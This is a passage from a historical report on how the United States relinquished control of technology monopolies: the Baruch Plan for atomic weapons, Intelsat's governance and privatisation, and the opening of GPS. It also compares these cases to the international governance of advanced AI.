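|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American order:** talks under way | Some scientific background | Bombs, plants, know-how | Nothing | Secrecy, its own program, the veto |
| Treaty in force, uranium survey done | Most remaining science, and secrecy about its ore supplies | Bombs, plants, know-how | Secrecy about its ore and perhaps its atomic sites, and the veto over punishment | Its scientists and whatever it has built |
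| Authority takes over production | Ownership of its plants, and production know-how | Finished bombs, bomb design, and the plants' location on its soil | The right to make its own bomb material | Its scientists and a much larger army |
| Control in "effective operation" | Its bombs and their design | Experienced staff, and any plants still on its soil | Nothing further | Its scientists and a much larger army |
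| **Soviet order:** three months after the ban | Its bombs and the right to make more | Plants, know-how, bomb material | The right to make bombs, with little means of checking | Secrecy, its laboratories, the veto |
| Control system agreed, if it ever is | Some secrecy, through inspection | Know-how and probably its plants | Some secrecy, through periodic inspection | The veto and most of its secrecy |

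The second row shows the problem with the order of steps the Americans proposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have quit after the survey, kept their bombs, and known much more about what the Soviets were doing.

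The survey would have covered every country, so it might also have exposed a secret American-led effort to buy up the world's uranium. Groves claimed that effort already covered 97 percent of output. But the Soviets had more to fear, because a list of their atomic sites could be used to plan an attack. Some Americans did want to bomb those sites. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

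Gromyko's sequence had a similar flaw, but this time the risk fell on the United States. It would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise it could not check, and the Soviets themselves conceded that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control. The immediate loss would have been smaller than Truman's remark about the gun suggests. At the end of 1946, the United States would have lost about seven bombs and kept the plants that could make more. But hardly anyone knew the number, and if the Americans had kept to the ban while the Soviets secretly broke it, the plants would have been no help for some time.

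Both governments faced a commitment problem, since each could accept the other's concession and then abandon the deal. Smaller steps might have helped if the two sides could have traded concessions of roughly equal value and reversed them when a deal collapsed. But while the Americans could rebuild a dismantled bomb as long as they kept the plants and the staff, the Soviets could not take back the location of a mine once they had revealed it. The Americans could not take back their know-how either, which is one reason they wanted to disclose it last.

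Baruch hoped that the certainty of punishment would make promises believable. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that abolishing the veto would do little to make punishment certain. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would either go to war or not, whatever the voting rules were. By then Baruch had stressed abolishing the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

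Inspection could not have solved the problem either. Inspectors thorough enough to convince the Americans that the Soviets had no secret program would also have learned enough to help the Americans destroy any open one. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied the Americans without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their survival.

The majority on the UN commission gave the commission itself the job of deciding when each stage was complete. This was an improvement on the 1946 Act, which left that judgement to Congress. But ten of the commission's twelve members had just voted with the United States. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice probably be American.

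### Did either government want a deal?

Historians have read the Baruch Plan as a sincere American offer, an offer designed to fail, or a proposal Stalin would have refused whatever its terms. The evidence for each concerns different people at different times, so the readings conflict less than they seem to.

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for the consultants who drafted the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, relying on the historians Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken, see every indication that the drafters believed it could work. The drafters had expected only to list options but ended up in unanimous agreement. Truman's sincerity is less clear. He was interested enough to let a proposal go to the United Nations, but he lost interest by mid-1946, once he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

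Doubts about the offer's sincerity focus mainly on Baruch. The historian Shane Maddock presents his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005), a short history for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". Baruch and other American officials also took care that the Soviets would be blamed if the talks failed.

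All this shows that Baruch would accept an agreement only on his own terms, not that he wanted none. He fought Acheson's group in private over penalties, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought the plan was only for show. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians conclude that Baruch's team considered the plan the most that the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a weaker one. That seems the better reading. Baruch could tolerate failure because he expected the American lead to last.

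Historians mostly had to guess at the Soviet side until the archives began to open. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's personal files. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn complained to his superiors that the Soviet delegation's "passive defense" made it look opposed to any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to approve a new point calling for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later.

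Molotov explained to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on control. The new point answered that attack without giving up the veto, so it was less of a move towards compromise than it might appear. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly in the meantime. A November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation still required a ban first and described a proposed system of production quotas as useless without one.

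Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself that the refusal was inevitable, though people often quote it as proof. Gromyko also added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, the Soviets refused partly because they did not believe the American promise, and a more believable one might have mattered to another Soviet leader. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The cables and the crash program suggest that Stalin himself would most likely have refused almost any terms.

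Moscow refused the Baruch Plan, so nobody found out whether Washington would have given up the bomb. The plan is therefore not an example of a monopolist keeping or breaking such a promise. It does show the terms a monopolist set for giving up control when nobody could force better ones on it. The United States put its largest sacrifice last and left the date open.

### Why American support was so thin

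Zaidi and Dafoe are struck that the idea of international control got as far as it did. Shock at Hiroshima and exhaustion after the war made people take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. But much of the support was shallow, and some was cynical. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. Other officials backed international control because voters liked it, or because a Soviet refusal would make good propaganda. These officials had no reason to keep supporting it when negotiations became difficult.

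Secrecy made the monopoly look more durable than it was. Groves usually told people that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, which was much closer. But secrecy rules kept such arguments from a proper hearing, and Groves could always imply that he knew something his critics did not. He was counting partly on control of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and because that control was also a state secret, few people could question the assumption.

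Military planners were no better informed. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had only a handful. A government that thinks it has twenty years will see little urgency in a deal that requires concessions now.

The public was confused too. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon make one anyway. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned opinion further against sharing. Domestic politics also hurt the effort at international control. The scientists who cared most about it spent much of 1946 lobbying over the Act on domestic control instead, and that fight made both questions more partisan. Truman's choice of Baruch as negotiator, which he soon regretted, won support in Congress, but Baruch knew little about the subject.

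Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan's failure had more causes than it needed, so better information and a better negotiator would not have produced a treaty. In their view, only very different circumstances, such as military parity between the two powers or a much less ambitious Soviet Union, could have changed the result. This limits their own advice. Secrecy and party politics explain why American support was weak, but if Stalin would have refused anyway, the outcome cannot show how much harm they did. Zaidi and Dafoe recognise that it is hard to learn from a single case, and recommend studying how people decided at each point rather than the final outcome. They also had far more American than Soviet material, though the cables that Holloway describes support their view of Stalin.

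### What writers on AI take from it

The plan is often compared to proposals to put advanced AI under one international body. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, a blog post of June 2026, tentatively concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than a partial agency with targeted powers. Events after 1949 give this some support. Governments could not agree on an Authority that owned every mine, but in 1957 they created the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body. However, the agency was easier to accept because nobody had to give up a bomb to join it. It is a model for limiting the spread of a technology, but it offers little guidance on how to get the technology away from those who already have it.

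The obstacles to an agreement were large, and by the second half of 1946 both sides showed little good faith. Two of the same post's suggestions therefore fit the record poorly: that a few small changes to history could have avoided much of the nuclear danger, and that even the best people negotiating in the best faith can fail.

An earlier reading, ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024), comes from a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI. It attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends first building trust through verification, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. The advice is sensible, but the comparison omits what had changed since 1946. By the 1970s both countries had large arsenals, so neither was asking the other to stay permanently behind. They could also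 check compliance largely by their own technical means, without sending inspectors to each other's territory. In 1946 the Soviets could reasonably fear that inspection would help an enemy bomb them, so ControlAI's description of the surrender of sovereignty in arms control as "largely symbolic" does not fit their case.

Whether the comparison holds depends on what an authority could control. In a RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI if AI proves very dangerous, takes large resources to build, and relies on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. Chips and data centres might meet the last condition, as uranium plants did, but model weights would not. A country that dismantled its bombs could at least let inspectors weigh the plutonium, whereas a project that claimed to have deleted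 its most powerful model would have no obvious way to prove that it had kept no copy. The last step in the American plan, giving up the weapon itself, would therefore be even harder to believe from an AGI project than it was in 1946.

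## Why did Intelsat lose its monopoly and become a private company?

In 1964 the United States, which led the world in communications satellites, signed a treaty creating Intelsat, an international organisation that owned satellites and sold their use to telephone companies and broadcasters. The treaty obliged the United States to reopen the terms of its control on a set schedule, whereas the Baruch Plan had left it free to decide when to give up the atomic bomb.

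The United States lost its majority of Intelsat's votes in 1973, after the renegotiation it had promised. Intelsat began to lose its monopoly on global satellite communications in the late 1980s, because the US government licensed competitors and because telephone companies laid optical fibre across the oceans. Its members turned it into a private company only in 2001, after more than a decade of competition.

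### An American company with foreign partners

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, but the United States was ahead in satellites that relay telephone calls and television. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and a satellite network that would reach developing countries. Forethought describes how his government also worried about AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T was planning its own satellites, which would probably have served little beyond the profitable routes to Europe.

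Congress responded with the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, which created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public task. COMSAT began on 1 February 1963, according to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone companies and ordinary investors each held half of the company's shares, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Its first share sale, in June 1964, raised $200 million.

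The Act committed the United States to a global system built with other nations. But Schwartz (1986) points out in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* that the Act also reserved the country's right to create additional systems if the national interest required them. President Reagan relied on that clause 22 years later.

Accounts differ on how much US allies influenced the American decision to share a satellite system. Forethought finds that the US government committed to a joint system before consulting anyone, under no substantial foreign pressure and without a serious plan for how it would work. In his memoir *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, former COMSAT employee Pelton recalls that American officials first expected COMSAT to sign a separate deal with each country, but European governments formed a bloc and insisted on an international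 organisation. Both accounts can be true, since the Europeans changed the form of a partnership the Americans had already volunteered.

The Europeans had little to bargain with. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. But the Americans needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least permit them, and to reserve radio frequencies for satellites.

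The two sides reached interim terms on 20 August 1964. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces them in full. The members would own the satellites jointly, in proportion to what each had paid. A committee of members would set policy, approve the ground stations and allot capacity. COMSAT would manage the system, including designing, buying and operating the satellites. The United States therefore shared ownership from the start, but its own company kept physical control.

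Contractors generally had to disclose what they invented while working for Intelsat, and any member could use those inventions without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's satellites. The rule excluded anything to do with rockets. A French manufacturer could therefore learn how to make parts for Intelsat's system without gaining the right to use those inventions in a competing system or the means to launch one.

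The treaty did not ban rival systems outright. Talks had stalled because European negotiators wanted any member to be free to build a separate system when its national interest required one. According to Schwartz, three things ended the deadlock: a preamble favouring a single global system, the chance to reopen the question later, and spoken assurances that members would stay within Intelsat in the meantime. Many Europeans later treated the preamble as only a statement of intent.

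### Sixty-one votes out of a hundred

Each member's votes equaled its quota, the percentage of the costs it had agreed to pay. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. They counted calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American quota.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent and the lowest it could fall to as 50.5 percent. The treaty lists the initial share as 61.0 percent, and so does *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an international law journal, so 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits transposed. The difference matters because countries that joined later could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would shrink every founder's share in proportion. The United States would keep a majority if it started from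 61.0 percent (61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent), but would fall to 49.9 percent if it started from 60.1.

| Votes | At signing | If newcomers took all 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Australia, Canada and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for a major decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | 49.4 |

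Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could pass them alone, provided that members with at least 8.5 other votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the prices charged to users, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. At signing this came to 73.5 votes. All the other members together had 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. The United States also needed some European support to pass them, because Australia, Canada and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them.

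The treaty made an exception for the decisions that Washington most wanted to settle quickly. If the committee failed to agree within sixty days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global system, the number of extra votes required dropped from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the combined total held by Australia, Canada and Japan. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them if those three countries sided with the Americans.

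Europe's power to block the remaining major decisions was also likely to fade. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join Australia, Canada and Japan to supply the additional 12.5 percent needed. The committee made most decisions unanimously, so these thresholds probably influenced bargaining more than they settled disputes.

### A duty to renegotiate, but no expiry date

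The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members would try to bring a permanent agreement into force by 1 January 1970. The permanent arrangements had to remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the money already invested, and give every member a chance to contribute to general policy.

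Nothing in this list required the United States to give up its majority. Under the treaty, the committee even had to consider making the interim terms permanent. Under its final article, the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, although Schwartz describes it as limited to five years. The members had a deadline for talks but not for reaching an agreement. If the talks failed, COMSAT would go on managing the satellites and casting more than half the votes, so a stalemate would have suited the United States.

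The United States accepted the duty to renegotiate because it wanted an agreement quickly. Telephone companies planned to expand transatlantic cable capacity greatly by 1966, which might have made satellites a poor investment. The negotiators reached an agreement two years after the 1962 Act because they included few partners and promised to settle the hard questions later.

The Americans also cared more about early decisions than late ones, above all the choice of satellite. AT&T had worked on satellites in lower orbits, which move across the sky. Covering the globe would have taken dozens of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite orbits about 22,300 miles up at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays above one spot, and three can cover nearly the whole planet. The American government wanted geostationary satellites because poorer countries and its own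 armed forces could use them with simpler ground equipment.

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. According to Forethought, the American negotiators expected to get control in the early years in exchange for promises about the later ones, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position after a few years. Each side therefore saw an advantage in signing. Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for AGI, concedes that a country that expected its lead to grow would have less reason to accept such a deal.

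The Americans got most of what they wanted from the interim years. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into geostationary orbit in April 1965, and the system covered the world in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing.

### How launch limits pushed Europe towards its own rocket

While the interim agreement was in force, the US government used export controls to keep its partners from building rival systems. President Johnson approved the policy in September 1965, and his adviser Walt Rostow later circulated a revised version. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) let agencies refuse to supply satellites, rockets, manufacturing methods or launches if the buyer would use them in ways that conflicted with a single global system. In judging a buyer's purpose, officials "need not rely on the intention stated by the requestor". The policy exempted ground stations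 and ordinary scientific publications.

The policy soon affected Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites that France and West Germany were building. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* attributes the project to technological, economic and political motives and a desire for prestige, but chiefly to the wish to catch up with the American aerospace industry. In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA for two launches. NASA replied that it would provide them for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any European satellite that might earn money, and chose a European rocket instead.

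That rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and the governments behind it cancelled it in 1973. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976, so France and West Germany went back to NASA, which put the two satellites into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones, which ended the hope that Symphonie would compete with Intelsat.

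Meanwhile, in July 1973, European governments had agreed to build another rocket, Ariane. The American launch policy was one of several reasons. France was already at odds with Washington over nuclear weapons and the dollar, and many Europeans thought their industry would fall permanently behind without advanced projects of its own. Britain disagreed and preferred to buy American launches, which were cheaper. Pelton adds a commercial motive, the hope of selling launches to Intelsat.

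That hope came true. A founder of the launch company Arianespace recalls in Via Satellite, a trade magazine, that Intelsat's first order for an Ariane launch made his plan for the company more credible. Washington had tried to protect Intelsat by limiting access to American rockets, but Intelsat helped to finance a competitor to them. By the early 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch business. The restrictions stopped Symphonie from competing, but they also gave Europe a reason to stop depending on American permission, as it later did in satellite navigation.

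### What the United States gave up in 1973

The United States kept its promise to call a conference, and delegates first met in Washington in February 1969. A committee spent that year narrowing down the competing proposals, and in 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. The final conference approved the text in May 1971.

The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, just over three years later than planned, and changed the American position in three ways. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much of the system the United States used. It transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff, a transition completed in 1979. It also let members set up separate regional systems if they first consulted Intelsat, which would assess whether the new system was technically compatible and whether it would cause significant economic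 harm. Intelsat's assessment was only advisory, although the Americans had wanted it to be binding.

The duty to renegotiate cannot fully explain these concessions. According to a note in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new terms needed the approval of two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still held about half of the quotas, so it could have kept the interim terms in force by refusing to sign.

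The United States had less reason to refuse than in 1964. The choices it cared about had already been made, and the system was working. It had also weakened its own argument for a single system by proposing separate satellites for domestic American traffic. Schwartz writes that the Europeans then pressed harder for regional systems. The United States also needed the other members to stay. In 1967 Edward Welsh, an official who advised the President on space, had warned that if regional systems grew up outside Intelsat, the international system would be the one to break up. European members had grounds for complaint. By 1972 the United States had supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat had spent 92 percent of its money there.

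So the promise of 1964 probably mattered mainly because it reopened negotiations when the Americans had something to lose if the talks failed. If the European governments had still been unable to consider a system of their own, a conference alone might have changed little.

The Americans also kept a power that the treaty did not mention, because Europe needed them to launch its satellites until it had its own rocket. In October 1970 the State Department promised to launch a European regional system unless Intelsat's members voted against it. Four months later, after lobbying by COMSAT and American manufacturers, it said that two-thirds of the members would have to vote in favour. The treaty did not make Intelsat's advice binding, but for several years American launch policy made it nearly binding in practice.

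The United States could not easily regain the majority and the manager's role for COMSAT that it lost in the treaty, because it would have needed the consent of governments that had just spent two years removing them. By July 2001, COMSAT's stake in Intelsat had fallen to 21.8 percent.

### Washington licenses the competition

The permanent agreement loosened American control of Intelsat but left its monopoly almost intact. The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Canada and the United States put up satellites for domestic traffic, and a European regional system, Eutelsat, began operating in 1982. But Intelsat was for years the only wholesale supplier of intercontinental telephone and television links with worldwide reach.

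The original argument for a monopoly was that a global satellite system was too risky and expensive for several companies to attempt. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005), testimony to Congress from a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) official, explains that this argument weakened as demand grew, equipment became cheaper, and companies that already ran domestic satellites wanted to expand abroad.

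Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to carry traffic to Europe or Latin America. One was Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat). Because of the applications, the government had to decide whether to keep supporting a single system. A committee of officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies recommended allowing competitors, with restrictions.

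On 28 November 1984, Reagan (1984) declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". He cited a clause Congress had put in the 1962 Act, so he needed no new law, and he promised only to consult Intelsat, as the treaty required.

The new companies could sell or lease capacity for television and for the internal networks of large businesses, but they could not connect to the public telephone network, so Intelsat kept the ordinary telephone traffic. The restriction also helped the government argue that the newcomers would not do Intelsat significant economic harm, which was the treaty's test for a separate system. Schwartz examines two other arguments that they met this test: that demand was growing fast enough for everybody, and that leasing bulk capacity counted as a specialised service to which looser rules applied.

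PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988, the same year the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened. Over the next decade, Intelsat lost its telephone traffic between major cities to such cables. Fibre may have hurt Intelsat more than PanAmSat did, because it took the telephone business that the restrictions had reserved for Intelsat. This loss didn't require a government vote, and Intelsat had no say over where telephone companies laid cable.

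Competition also undermined the way Intelsat served poor countries. Its rules required it to charge the same prices everywhere, so when rivals forced it to lower its prices in rich countries, it also had to lower them on routes where it faced no competition and could have charged much more. Forethought considers this one reason developed countries stopped supporting the organisation. Another was the end of the Cold War, which left the United States with less need to win over developing countries with satellites.

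The United States gave up less in 1984 than it would have twenty years earlier. Its vote in Intelsat could no longer exceed 40 percent, and the companies waiting for licences were American. By ending the monopoly, it exchanged a shrinking share in a joint organisation for a market in which its own companies were strong. The monopoly did end, but these advantages make its end an unusual case of a government acting against an organisation it had founded.

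### Why Intelsat's owners wanted a company

The new competitors soon complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages. As a treaty organisation, it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax in the countries it served. Its members were mostly state telephone companies, and many of them also decided which foreign satellites could operate in their country. A company like PanAmSat might therefore have to ask a part-owner of its main rival for a licence.

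American customers had a related complaint about COMSAT. A law review article on proposals for reform, *2001* (Wong, 1998), describes COMSAT as a legal monopoly, the only company that could sell access to Intelsat in the United States. It was also immune from American antitrust law in that role. In exchange, the FCC regulated its finances, and no investor could own more than 10 percent of it.

Some of Intelsat's own members also came to want a change, because it could not respond to the market as fast as a private company. By the 1990s well over a hundred governments belonged to it. The status that protected it from lawsuits and taxes also made it slow, and once it had real competitors, the slowness began to outweigh the protection. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites into a separate Dutch company, New Skies, and in 1999 it announced that it would become a private company.

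This does not prove that privatisation was voluntary. In May 1998, the year before the announcement, the US House of Representatives had voted 403 to 16 for a bill to force the change. The bill died in the Senate, but Intelsat must have known how large the House majority was. Pressure from Congress and Intelsat's commercial interest both favoured privatisation, and the record does not show which would have been enough alone.

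### American licences as leverage

Congress passed a similar bill in March 2000, the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act. It could not dissolve an organisation that belonged to more than 140 countries, but it could make access to the American market depend on what those countries did. The Act required the FCC, when it licensed Intelsat's services in the United States, to consider whether Intelsat had become a profit-making company, given up its special privileges, made its board largely independent of its former members, and offered shares to the public.

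The European Commission objected in August 2000 that the Act might break international trade rules, and said it would consider a formal dispute if the United States used it against European interests. Because Intelsat complied with the Act, the FCC never had to refuse a licence and the Commission never brought a dispute.

On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred almost all its assets and debts to Intelsat, Ltd., a company in Bermuda. Each member received shares in proportion to its investment, so ownership hardly changed at first. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) calculates that former members held 86.1 percent of the new company and still held 76.6 percent in May 2004. But Intelsat could immediately be taxed and sued like its competitors.

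The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization remained as a small treaty organisation that owns no satellites. Its job was to check that the company kept the whole world connected and honoured its commitments to poor countries that relied on it heavily. The governments thus gave up ownership and management but kept a right to supervise the public service that had justified the monopoly.

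The public share offering was the condition that was repeatedly postponed. Congress wanted the offering to dilute the former members' stakes and so weaken their reason to favour Intelsat when choosing a satellite supplier. The original deadline was October 2001, but the FCC and Congress each moved it twice, eventually to 30 June 2005. In December 2003 the FCC warned that it would revoke Intelsat's American licences if the company missed the deadline, and Intelsat filed the paperwork for the offering in March 2004. Congress extended the deadline again in May, and Intelsat withdrew the filing later that month.

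In August 2004 the company's board agreed to sell it to four private investors instead. Congress changed the law that October so that Intelsat could skip the offering if its former members' ownership had fallen substantially by other means. The sale closed on 28 January 2005 and, according to an Intelsat official, removed the former members entirely. The deadline did not hold, but the sale achieved its purpose of reducing the former members' ownership, probably more completely than a share offering would have. The threat to revoke the licences was hard to carry out because it would have cut off American customers as well as Intelsat.

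### Did the ORBIT Act open the market?

In 2004, GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed officials, five satellite companies and six experts, who were scholars and lawyers, about whether the Act had worked. All five companies and four of the experts said that selling satellite services outside the United States had become easier over the previous decade. All five companies and four experts also credited World Trade Organization agreements in which governments had promised to open their telecommunications markets. Two companies and one expert also pointed to the worldwide privatisation of state telephone companies.

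Only one company credited the ORBIT Act itself, arguing that breaking the link between Intelsat and its owners had encouraged foreign telephone companies to consider other suppliers. Many of the others thought the Act had made little or no difference, because markets were already opening when Congress passed it.

Eleven interviews are a small sample, and the companies had commercial reasons for their answers. Some of Intelsat's rivals wanted the FCC to do more for them, which gave them a motive to call the Act's results disappointing. But their answers are consistent with what happened before the Act passed. Trade commitments on telecommunications had taken effect in 1998, PanAmSat had been operating for a decade, and Intelsat had already decided to privatise. GAO was asking about access to foreign markets, and the Act may well have had less influence on that than on the terms of privatisation,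 such as the independent board and the loss of immunity.

Intelsat kept some advantages after losing its legal privileges. Several people told GAO that telephone companies kept buying from it out of habit after thirty years, and two said that changing supplier could mean replacing costly ground equipment. Some countries still favoured their own satellites or took a long time to license foreign ones. In others, Intelsat remained the only supplier because there was too little traffic to attract competitors. All five companies said they knew of no attempt by Intelsat to obtain exclusive rights.

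### Intelsat after the sale

In July 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, whose application had helped end Intelsat's monopoly. Intelsat regained some of its former size through the purchase but still had to compete with other satellite operators and fibre. It finally sold shares to the public in April 2013, when no law required it to.

The owners had borrowed much of the money for this growth. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2020 with nearly $15 billion of debt, and emerged in February 2022 owing less than half as much. In July 2025 SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of the company for about $3.1 billion. SES's American arm had been one of the competitors that GAO consulted in 2004. SpaceX, which didn't need anyone's permission to compete with Intelsat, had built Starlink, a network of thousands of low-orbit satellites, and by 2025 both Intelsat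 and SES were losing customers to it.

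## What did the United States give up when it opened GPS?

Unlike Intelsat's members, who eventually sold their satellites to private investors, the US government still owns and runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a navigation network that it built for its armed forces and now lets anyone use for free. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced the end of Selective Availability, a feature designed to make the civilian signal less accurate. The government kept an encrypted military signal and the means to block the civilian signal in a war zone, and for years it could also have turned Selective Availability back on.

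### How GPS finds a position

A GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Lindström and Gasparini (2003), in *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications*, explain that three such distances would in theory fix a position. But a receiver's clock is never exactly right, and its error adds the same amount to every distance:

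measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The receiver therefore needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. The network has at least 24 satellites orbiting at an altitude of about 20,200 kilometres, so a receiver can normally pick up five.

Selective Availability made civilian GPS less accurate by altering the satellites' clock signals and the orbital data they broadcast, according to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Light travels 100 metres in a third of a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors cause large position errors. The errors differed from satellite to satellite, so a receiver could not correct for them as it would for a fault in its own clock, and they varied in a way that prevented users from quickly averaging them out. Civilian receivers were accurate to within about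 100 metres 95 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 metres without the feature. The alterations followed a code, which let authorised military receivers remove them.

The Pentagon began deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in March 1990 but stopped that September, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War. The forces were short of military receivers and had bought thousands of civilian ones, so the degraded signal would have misled American troops. The Pentagon resumed the degradation in July 1991.

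### Reagan's offer and the engineers' workaround

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. About two weeks later the White House (1983) announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it became operational, which it expected to happen in 1988.

This offer was fairly modest, though it is often remembered as the moment GPS became public. It covered aircraft, did not mention accuracy, and concerned a system that would not be fully operational until 1995. Selective Availability was already part of the design. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reports that the military originally called it "accuracy denial" and chose the gentler name when civilians began using GPS in the late 1980s.

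Civilian engineers soon found a way around the degraded signal. A station at a precisely surveyed spot can use its known position to calculate the error in each satellite's signal, then broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. This technique, called differential GPS, gave positions to within 1 to 7 metres, better than the undegraded signal alone.

By 2000 the US Coast Guard had a network of correction stations for ships and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing a system for aircraft, so one part of the government was paying to cancel errors that another part had introduced. The Department of Transportation was investing roughly $100 million to $120 million that year in correction systems, though these also warned pilots and sailors when a GPS signal was faulty and would have been useful even without Selective Availability. An enemy with the right receiver could use the corrections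 too. Selective Availability still reliably hampered only people without correction equipment, such as hikers and owners of small boats.

### The promise of 1996

Congress acted before the President did. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996* (1996), which became law that February, barred the Secretary of Defense from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless he submitted a plan. The plan had to include ways to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians or American troops, military receivers that were harder to jam, and a date for each. Selective Availability stayed on after May, so the Pentagon presumably submitted a plan. The law required work on a replacement but didn't force the military to give up the feature.

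Clinton signed his own directive on 28 March. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) states the government's "intention" to stop using Selective Availability within a decade, while giving the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000 the President would decide each year whether to keep using it, after a recommendation from the Secretary of Defense.

The directive would not have forced the president in office in 2006 to switch the feature off, and any successor could have replaced the whole policy with a signature. Intelsat's interim agreement gave the United States obligations to other governments, but no other party could hold the President to this directive.

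The directive also committed the government to keeping the civilian signal free and available worldwide and to promoting GPS as an international standard. It made the Department of Transportation co-chair, with the Pentagon, of a new board to manage the system. But the Pentagon would still buy and operate the satellites, maintain a more precise service for the military, and develop ways to stop hostile forces from using GPS.

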